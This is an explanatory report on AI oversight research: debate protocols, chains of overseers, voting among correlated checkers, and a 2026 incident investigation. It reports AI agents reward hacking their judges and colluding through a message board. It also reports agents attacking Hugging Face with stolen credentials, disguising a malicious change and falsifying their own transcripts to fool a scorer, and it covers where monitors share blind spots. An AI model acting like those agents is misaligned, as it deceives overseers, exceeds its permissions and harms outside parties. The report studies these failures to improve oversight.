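This assumes that hard questions divide into parts that someone can answer separately, and that the imitation is faithful. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that the result is expected to be safe because everything the stronger AI can do originates in human supervision. An imperfect copy weakens that reasoning, and the next round may copy the imperfection. The original experiments used algorithmic problems, which are much easier to divide and mark than a question such as whether a medical trial was fair.

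Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person or a weaker AI picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one debater that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns a wrong value, and the other debater defends it by tracing the function step by step. The dispute narrows to which version of a library the company runs, which a person can quickly look up without understanding the rest of the code.

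Debate doesn't require trust in either debater, but it assumes that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. It also needs a judge who can settle the last, narrow question correctly.

All three methods remain largely research proposals. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

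### What the theory of debate guarantees

Irving and his co-authors proved in 2018 that a judge with limited computing power can reach the right answer to problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a calculation with m elementary operations, such a judge needs to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. One debater writes out every step of the calculation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

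Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters face obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into very hard subclaims. The other debater may know that one of the subclaims is false but be unable to tell which one.

The 2025 prover-estimator protocol deals with this by requiring the opponent only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. The first debater must then show that one of these estimates is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the opponent wins. But some correct arguments also lose, because the protocol rejects any argument whose conclusion depends on tiny changes in the estimates. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier draft's main theorem. The error came from how that draft defined this sensitivity.

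*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a simpler rule. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it, and a debater, Alice, says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If her opponent, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing an error. After ten random picks, the chance that he has missed every error is about 5%.

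If Alice had claimed 50 supporting papers, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check them all. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to such errors, in which case Alice loses. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. This guarantee covers every question, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee against dishonest arguments holds only on average over many questions.

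Adding levels still requires many more debates, because Bob has to pick a false claim at every level. If deciding whether a paper is sound requires a similar argument about its evidence, and that evidence requires another, a one in four chance at each of three levels becomes a 1 in 64 chance overall. Bob would need about 190 repeated debates for a 95% chance of exposing the error. That is far less work than checking all 970,299 claims at the bottom, but each further level multiplies the number of debates by about four. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

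These proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers assumed to be correct, but actual judges have their own beliefs.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

Overseers are exposed to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, whenever the system they are checking is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions and let them consult GPT-4. The model could answer 75% of the questions correctly by itself, and the participants knew it was right most of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, which did not improve accuracy overall but did help on the questions the model had got wrong.

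In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had produced more hopeful results. They concluded that its participants probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Overseers also have more reason to defer to a better model, so its remaining errors may be harder to catch.

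Debate did correct some mistaken beliefs in a larger study. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known scientific and technical subjects and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief. Questioning a single AI that argued for one assigned answer did not help. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging, but these judges still got more than two in five questions wrong.

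Debate had mixed results for AI judges. When the researchers supplied no belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop small enough to be chance. When they did supply one, debate mostly reinforced it for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false general belief and rose slightly with a true one. Increasing the panel from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference.

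In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such uneven results. They had one model solve programming or logic problems, a critic assess the solution, and a weaker model judge it. In three of five pairings, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal did not measurably improve the score. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

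Extra rounds can matter more during training, when a model has time to adapt to its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. This resembles one link of a chain, in which an older model oversees the training of a newer one.

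Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, an extra round of debate made up for it. They also had to limit the length of critiques because otherwise the critic came to win almost every debate.

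Some of the largest reported gains are hard to verify. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a very small model debated with much stronger ones, and the accuracy of their verdicts rose by about 30 percentage points. But the software substituted a default verdict whenever it could not read a model's answer, and did not record how often this happened.

The gap in capability between overseer and overseen also matters. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested 16 combinations of judge and agent, using models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and found that AI judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents grew larger. The advantage of formal checks over AI judges grew with the size of the agent. If large gaps in capability make oversight hard, an obvious thing to try is a chain of overseers with smaller gaps between them.

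### The arithmetic of nested oversight

In nested oversight, a trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of one that is stronger still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculate how likely such a chain is to succeed. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

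p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of games, and one 400 points ahead wins about 91%.

Each model has a rating for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. It also has two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues relate game skill E to general ability g with a curve in three parts:

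- E = E₁ when g is at or below a threshold g₁, because the player is not yet able to play the game.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂, where α is the skill gained per point of general ability.
- E = E₂ at or above g₂, because the player has mastered the game and more ability is no use.

They tested the curve on a game in which players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts by saying "1" and then always reaches 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. The models' results followed the expected curve, which is flat, then rises, then flattens again because a model that has found this strategy has nothing more to learn.

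All the steps in a chain must succeed, so the chance for n steps is the product

P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Dividing the distance into more steps raises each p but adds another p to multiply. The balance is easiest to see if one point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles (both slopes are 1). The formula then becomes

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400)]⁻ⁿ

Here A is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final opponent. D is the domain gap, the final opponent's lead over the first overseer in the game itself. The table shows the results when A is 400.

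| Steps | Each step, D = 0 | Whole chain, D = 0 | Each step, D = 500 | Whole chain, D = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 15.1% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 20.7% | 0.9% |

With a domain gap of 0, the first overseer plays as well as the final opponent despite being 400 points behind in general ability. The game therefore strongly favours overseers, and adding an intermediate model makes the chain more likely to succeed. A third step makes each game easier, but not by enough to offset the risk of losing the extra game. A ten-step chain would succeed only about 31% of the time.

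With a domain gap of 500, the game favours the overseer's opponent even when both players have the same general ability. Shorter steps make each game easier for the overseer, but it still loses most games, so every extra step makes the chain more likely to fail. A single step is therefore the best policy, but it fails about 19 times in 20.

Training experiments also suggest that short steps are easier. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters improved more when its supervisor was the same size than when the supervisor had 1.5 billion.

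### The results for four games

Engels and colleagues measured the actual slopes in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy through discussion. In debate, a judge chooses between two AI debaters, who count as the opponents. In the code game, one model hides a flaw in a program and another has to decide whether the program has a flaw. In the wargame, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

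At a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game, the estimated chances of successful oversight were:

| Game | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Code review | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

Debate beats guessing by less than two percentage points, since a judge who picked one of the two sides at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a player making random moves would almost never win. Elasky and colleagues correctly note that debate had the highest success rate of the four, but these different baselines make that a poor reason to prefer it.

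How much each side improved with general ability is more informative than the ranking. In debate, judges improved but debaters did not, and in the wargame, overseers improved but their opponents did not. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. In these three games, the best number of steps rose with the gap in ability, because stronger overseers had a growing advantage. In the code game, ability helped the opponents much more than the overseers. Two steps were best there for a middle range of gaps, and one step for larger gaps.

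These percentages are weak forecasts for current systems. The models date from early 2025 or before, and their general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377. No two models were more than 274 points apart, so the results for a 400-point gap come from extending straight lines beyond the data. The code game shows how much this extrapolation matters, because even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest overseers.

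The opponents were also following instructions to play a part. A model that learned to resist oversight during training might behave differently. Escaping in a story generated by another model also differs from escaping from a real computer.

The games tested single steps, and multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that they are independent. Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may affect one another, which could make errors either worse or milder. If three steps that each succeed 90% of the time always failed together, the whole chain would succeed 90% of the time, not 72.9%.

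A larger problem is that an overseer can succeed by finding a hidden flaw, which shows that the stronger model is untrustworthy, but nested oversight needs a stronger model that is fit to be the next overseer. Developers would have to retrain or replace the flawed model and then establish that the new version was sound, and none of the four games measures that.

Carro et al., Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. experimented with newer models, but each also tested only one step.

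### Critics of critics

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) stacked several levels of critics, although they tested accuracy on exam questions and not resistance to an opponent. A first-level critic compared two answers to a question and gave a verdict. A second-level critic compared two such critiques, and a third-level critic compared two critiques of critiques.

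When people did all the work, each added level improved accuracy. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for people answering alone to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% at the first, second and third levels. Much of this gain came from the extra effort. A third-level verdict takes about as much work as seven separate answers, and a majority vote among seven answers was right 85.9% of the time. A vote among second-level critics, which took similar effort, was right 91.2% of the time. The test had 64 questions, so the third level's advantage over that vote was fewer than two questions.

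When people judged answers and critiques written by AI, they were less accurate at the third level than at the second in three of four comparisons. AI critics judging AI work gained little from any level.

The results for one of the models, Qwen2.5 14B, suggest why. Its third level gave the right answer 98.9% of the time when the two judgements it received were both right, 1.3% when both were wrong, and 52.3% when they disagreed. It mostly repeated the level below, and was close to guessing when that level was divided. A critic that could run a program or look up a source would have had other evidence to use.

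## Can unreliable checkers make a reliable system?

Several checkers that work in parallel and vote can be much more reliable than any one of them, if each is right often enough and they rarely make the same mistake. The mathematics is well established, but language models often fail the second condition. In two large studies, the more accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

### Reliable machines from faulty parts

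In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952 lectures, printed in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer from parts that fail at random. The basic device takes three inputs and outputs whichever answer at least two of them give.

Suppose three checkers examine the same program, each gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or if all three are:

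3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time. If nine checkers voted in three groups of three, and the groups' verdicts went to a second vote, the result would be wrong only about 0.23% of the time. But voting increases the error rate when checkers are wrong more than half the time. If each were wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three would be wrong about 65% of the time.

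Whatever counts the votes can fail too, and von Neumann allowed for this. If each input is wrong with probability p and the voting device errs with probability v, the result is wrong with probability

p′ = v + (1 − 2v)(3p² − 2p³)

With p at 10% and v at 1%, the result is wrong 3.7% of the time. A second round of voting reduces this to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it towards 1.03%, just above the voting device's own error rate. If the device errs at least one time in six, repeated voting moves the error rate towards 50%, the same as a coin toss.

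The limit of one in six applies to an idealised case. To work for any circuit, von Neumann's first method needed parts that erred less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly tripled the number of parts for each step in the calculation. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed more parts than there are electrons in the universe.

His second method replaces each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Von Neumann considered a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds, and parts that err 0.5% of the time. With bundles of 14,000 wires, the machine could run for about eight hours between errors, and bundles 25% larger would make it about 1,600 times more reliable.

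These figures depend on errors staying scattered. Von Neumann's design shuffles the wires in each bundle. Otherwise, a machine with feedback could preserve and repeat a mistake, and errors would build up instead of cancelling. He also admitted that it was unrealistic to assume that every part has the same constant error rate, whatever its inputs and history.

An ordinary circuit can be no more reliable than the last part before its output. Bundles also remove this limit, but oversight usually has to end in a single decision, such as whether to release a model. Someone or something has to read the final bundle to make that decision, and can misread it.

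### When some members lie

A dishonest checker can do more damage than a randomly faulty one, because it can give different answers to different colleagues. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this using an army whose generals communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to attack or retreat, but some generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

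Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose one lieutenant is ordered to attack, but the other says he was ordered to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the other is lying or the commander sent two different orders.

With four generals, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they received and follow the majority. If one of them lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same set of reports and reach the same decision. A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, so tolerating two takes seven members. Unforgeable signatures remove this requirement, because a lieutenant can then prove what the commander sent.

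The protocol guarantees agreement, but the members can agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty device supplies meaningless data, the protocol can ensure only that all the working computers use the same data. The protocol also assumes a limit on the number of traitors. Four AI monitors can tolerate one corrupt member, but if three of them run the same model and that model has a hidden flaw, the group may have three traitors, and the protocol would not reveal this.

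### What shared failures cost

A common-cause failure is reliability engineers' term for several parts failing for one shared reason, as when a flood reaches both of a hospital's backup generators. The beta-factor model, the simplest way to estimate the effect, divides each part's failures into those that affect it alone and those that come from a common cause. The common-cause fraction is called β. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software manual page, explains that all the parts in a group fail together whenever the common cause occurs.

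Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults, and a fifth of those misses are shared (β = 0.2). Each checker then misses 8% of faults for reasons of its own, and another 2% get past both for a shared reason. Together they miss approximately

0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264

or 2.64% of faults. If their misses were independent, they would miss only 1%. The difference grows with the number of checkers:

| Checkers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a fifth of misses are shared |
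|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Adding checkers doesn't remove the 2% of faults that they all miss, so making the checkers more different can help more than adding another one. If only a tenth of their misses were shared, two checkers would together miss 1.81% of faults, which is less than the three checkers in the table miss.

The model is crude, because a real fault may get past two checkers but not the third. It also needs a value for β, and people who build several versions of something tend to assume it is close to zero.

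### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The case for the method rested on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

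Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

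Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Programs from the two universities also failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those too. The Irvine program failed only 936 tests in total, so if their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed any of the same tests.

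The specification does not seem to have caused these mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others had also made.

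The published counts suggest that voting among programs helps, although the experiment is sometimes taken to show that it is useless. An average program failed on about 702 tests in a million. If a vote fails whenever two of its three programs fail, an average group of three would have failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about one. Voting therefore made failures roughly 19 times rarer, but they were still more than 30 times as common as independence would predict, so an engineer who assumed independence would have been badly overconfident in the system.

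Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems. Their programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce and that people are experimenting with the method, so the question has become practical again. But versions written by one model are likely to have more in common than programs written by 27 students.

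### When extra guards reduce security

Checkers can also affect one another's work, which the beta-factor model ignores. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States quickly added guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons:

- **Shared faults.** Each new guard might be working for the attackers, and one insider can defeat the rest of a small force.
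- **Shirking.** Guards may put in less effort when they expect their colleagues to deal with a problem.
- **Overconfidence.** An organisation that feels better protected may take more risks.

The argument about shirking depends heavily on how much effort each guard loses, as Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out. Sagan's example starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn's alternative takes off 15% of what remains. The two assumptions give very different results for the whole force:

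| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition takes off 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn found the second assumption more plausible, since many facilities employ far more than six guards and presumably have some reason to. There was no public data to settle the matter, so he suggested collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. He also noted that larger forces can require two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe.

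In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Adding guards could reduce security when they shared faults, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did not make the system backfire, though a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions.

Adding more AI checkers probably won't make each one less careful, but it might make the people around them less careful. An engineer who knows that three AI reviewers will check a change to a program may read it less carefully. Managers may also give an agent access to more systems because it has more monitors. If the monitors share a blind spot, the wider access increases the possible damage, while the extra monitors reduce the chance of it by less than the managers think.

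### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

To find out how far AI models fail together, researchers need a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds chance:

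similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer to 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

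The full measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence. Unlike an earlier measure, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This matters for voting because checkers that give different wrong answers may at least reveal that something needs attention.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study AI judges. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in their own words, and nine models judged the answers without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, since more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

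For example, a large Qwen model judged that a much smaller Qwen model had answered 71% of the questions correctly and that a large Llama model had answered 67% correctly. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, marked with an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A company that replaced a model's self-assessment with a similar model's judgement would therefore remove less of the bias than it might expect.

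*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

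Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. But a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The same study shows how shared errors distort judging. A judge that gets a question wrong marks the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also marks right answers to that question as wrong, so it underrates stronger models. A weaker judge overseeing a stronger model therefore has trouble recognising the answers that make that model stronger.

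### Better models, more similar errors

Both studies found that errors became more alike as models became more accurate. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for company and, where known, design and size. If this pattern continues, checkers will share more blind spots just as people become less able to find the remaining errors.

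Part of the pattern may come from the tests. If an answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer, and the researchers will record a shared mistake. As models make fewer real mistakes, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from reviewing a program or an agent's conduct, and the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

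A newer study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), offers similar evidence. It compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on marking against written criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, even when each supplier's higher-tier version was used. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev.

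This is a problem for an obvious way to save money, which is to let a cheap judge decide the cases it is sure about and send the rest to a second judge. The cheap judge would never send on its confident errors, and the second judge would probably repeat them anyway. The study cannot show whether the cause is shared training, conventions that the human markers never wrote down, or disagreement among the markers.

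A developer can choose a second checker by how many of the first one's misses it catches. Suppose the developer plants 1,000 faults and the current checker misses 100 of them. Candidate A misses only 50, but 40 of those are faults the current checker also misses. Candidate B misses 150, but shares only 15 with the current checker. B is the better choice, even though it misses more faults on its own, because only 15 faults would get past the pair instead of 40. Planting faults also avoids the problem of wrong answer keys, though it can only test for kinds of fault that somebody thought of.

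Differences between models can help in training too. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model generally gained more when the two models' mistakes were less similar before training. This relationship weakened but remained after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

### Holding harm to a target rate

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that does not require independent overseers. They call it Calibrated Collective Oversight, and it works as a control loop:

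1. An AI agent proposes several actions and scores each one for usefulness, U. One of the options is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing.
2. Several weaker overseers also score the actions. Each action receives a penalty, Δ, which adds up how far the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default.
3. The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ sets how cautious the system is.
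4. The system then learns whether the action caused harm, and adjusts λ.

The adjustment is

new λ = λ + s(h − α)

where h is 1 if there was harm and 0 if there was none, α is the target rate of harm, and s is the size of the step. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. One harmful action therefore offsets nine harmless ones. If more than one action in ten causes harm, λ keeps rising and the system falls back on the default more often. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, even if an opponent chooses the situations, provided that the default is harmless and the overseers' scores always distinguish it from the other options.

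In the first experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each of 300 programming tasks. The most thorough solution had a 50% chance of coming from an agent secretly instructed to insert a security flaw. The overseers were ten separate runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each of which saw the solution and four random files from the project. With a 10% target, the system accepted a sabotaged solution on 9.7% of the tasks. In a text-based adventure game, where the harms were ethical violations such as lying or stealing, the rate was 10.9% with the same target.

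In the programming test, the system met the target but solved only 15.3% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% when it always chose the most thorough solution and 12.0% when it always chose the default. If it had ignored the overseers and chosen the most thorough solution at random on 17.6% of the tasks, it would have accepted sabotage at the same rate and solved about 15.0%. The overseers' judgement therefore added only about one solved task in 300, and the system met the target almost entirely because of the feedback about harm.

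The overseers seem to have helped more in the game. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about as well as it did without oversight.

Like a thermostat, the method depends on its sensor. The researchers knew which solutions contained sabotage because they had arranged it, but a company would need another source of information. If that source missed half of all harmful actions, the system would hold reported harm at 10% while actual harm was 20%. Over a long period, random errors that cancel out would do little damage, unlike a consistent blind spot. The harm signal is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the assumption that the default is safe. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in practice the signal may come from another fallible judge.

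They also say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The system becomes more cautious only after it has learned of some harm, which is too late if nobody can undo the first failure.

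## What has happened when AI checked AI?

AI checkers did much useful work in 2026, but the people who relied on them often couldn't tell how much the checkers had missed. In the best-documented case, three researchers investigated a hacking incident with help from an AI model that had taken part in it. Other researchers tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled, and the best auditors found most of the misconduct. If misconduct were rare, though, a company using auditors with the same error rates would get about sixty false alarms for every real case.

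### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution, and they seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

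*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

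Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, together they would contain roughly two billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 60 years to read them. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to cover the same text in under seven minutes.

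They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysis agents often managed large trees of sub-agents, so a finding could pass through several AI systems before a person saw it. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut off.

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They noticed no specific lie, but were not confident that they would have. They also worried that reading about agents that colluded might make the model more likely to collude. When they searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person about the misconduct, they found only three to six that considered it and none that did it. That is a poor record for a model now asked to report on its peers, although this finding also comes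 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the analysis agents went wrong

Some errors were ordinary. An analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors.

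Bias is harder to deal with because it pushes many findings in the same direction. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and described the change as a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

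The investigators then had another analysis agent review the behaviour. It concluded that the original account may have overstated the problem, because the agent under investigation had obtained approval from the message board and might have thought the repository's owner approved too. But the message board consisted of other agents engaged in the same misconduct, so its approval did not excuse the behaviour. The original account was already too mild, and the extra review made it milder. A chain of such reviewers could converge on a lenient verdict whatever the first account said, just as a recursion can converge on the same wrong number from any starting value.

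This is one episode, and Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either analysis agent understated the deception on purpose. They do not report how often a further review improved or worsened an account, so we can't tell from this episode whether a second AI reviewer helps on average. The lenient reading can also be right. When another agent wrote that a certain method would look "less suspicious", an analysis agent explained this as an attempt to satisfy an automatic filter rather than fool a person, which may well be right. An analyst instructed to assume the worst would make the opposite mistake and overstate the deception.

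The results also depended heavily on the question asked. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by making it appear that a command had returned a result it hadn't. After the investigators came across examples, they searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total. Even that search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Under a narrow definition, 20% or more of the agents were counted as interested in tampering, compared with around 50% under earlier, looser definitions.

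The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious experiments, and the agents seem to have wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The researchers looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they cannot exclude it. A second analyst reading the same transcript might not help, because a successful forgery would mislead both.

### What the people could check

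The investigators read many of the messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. An analysis agent had usually chosen the transcript passages, but the investigators also read some at random and some that OpenAI's researchers recommended. Reading a flagged passage can show that the agent was wrong to flag it, but can't show what the agent passed over.

Reading transcripts at random can reveal omissions, but it is inefficient when they are rare. Suppose the analysts had overlooked a serious episode in ten of the 1,300 transcripts. If the investigators read 30 random transcripts in full, they would have about a 21% chance of finding any of the ten. At two million tokens each, those 30 transcripts would take a person well over a year to read.

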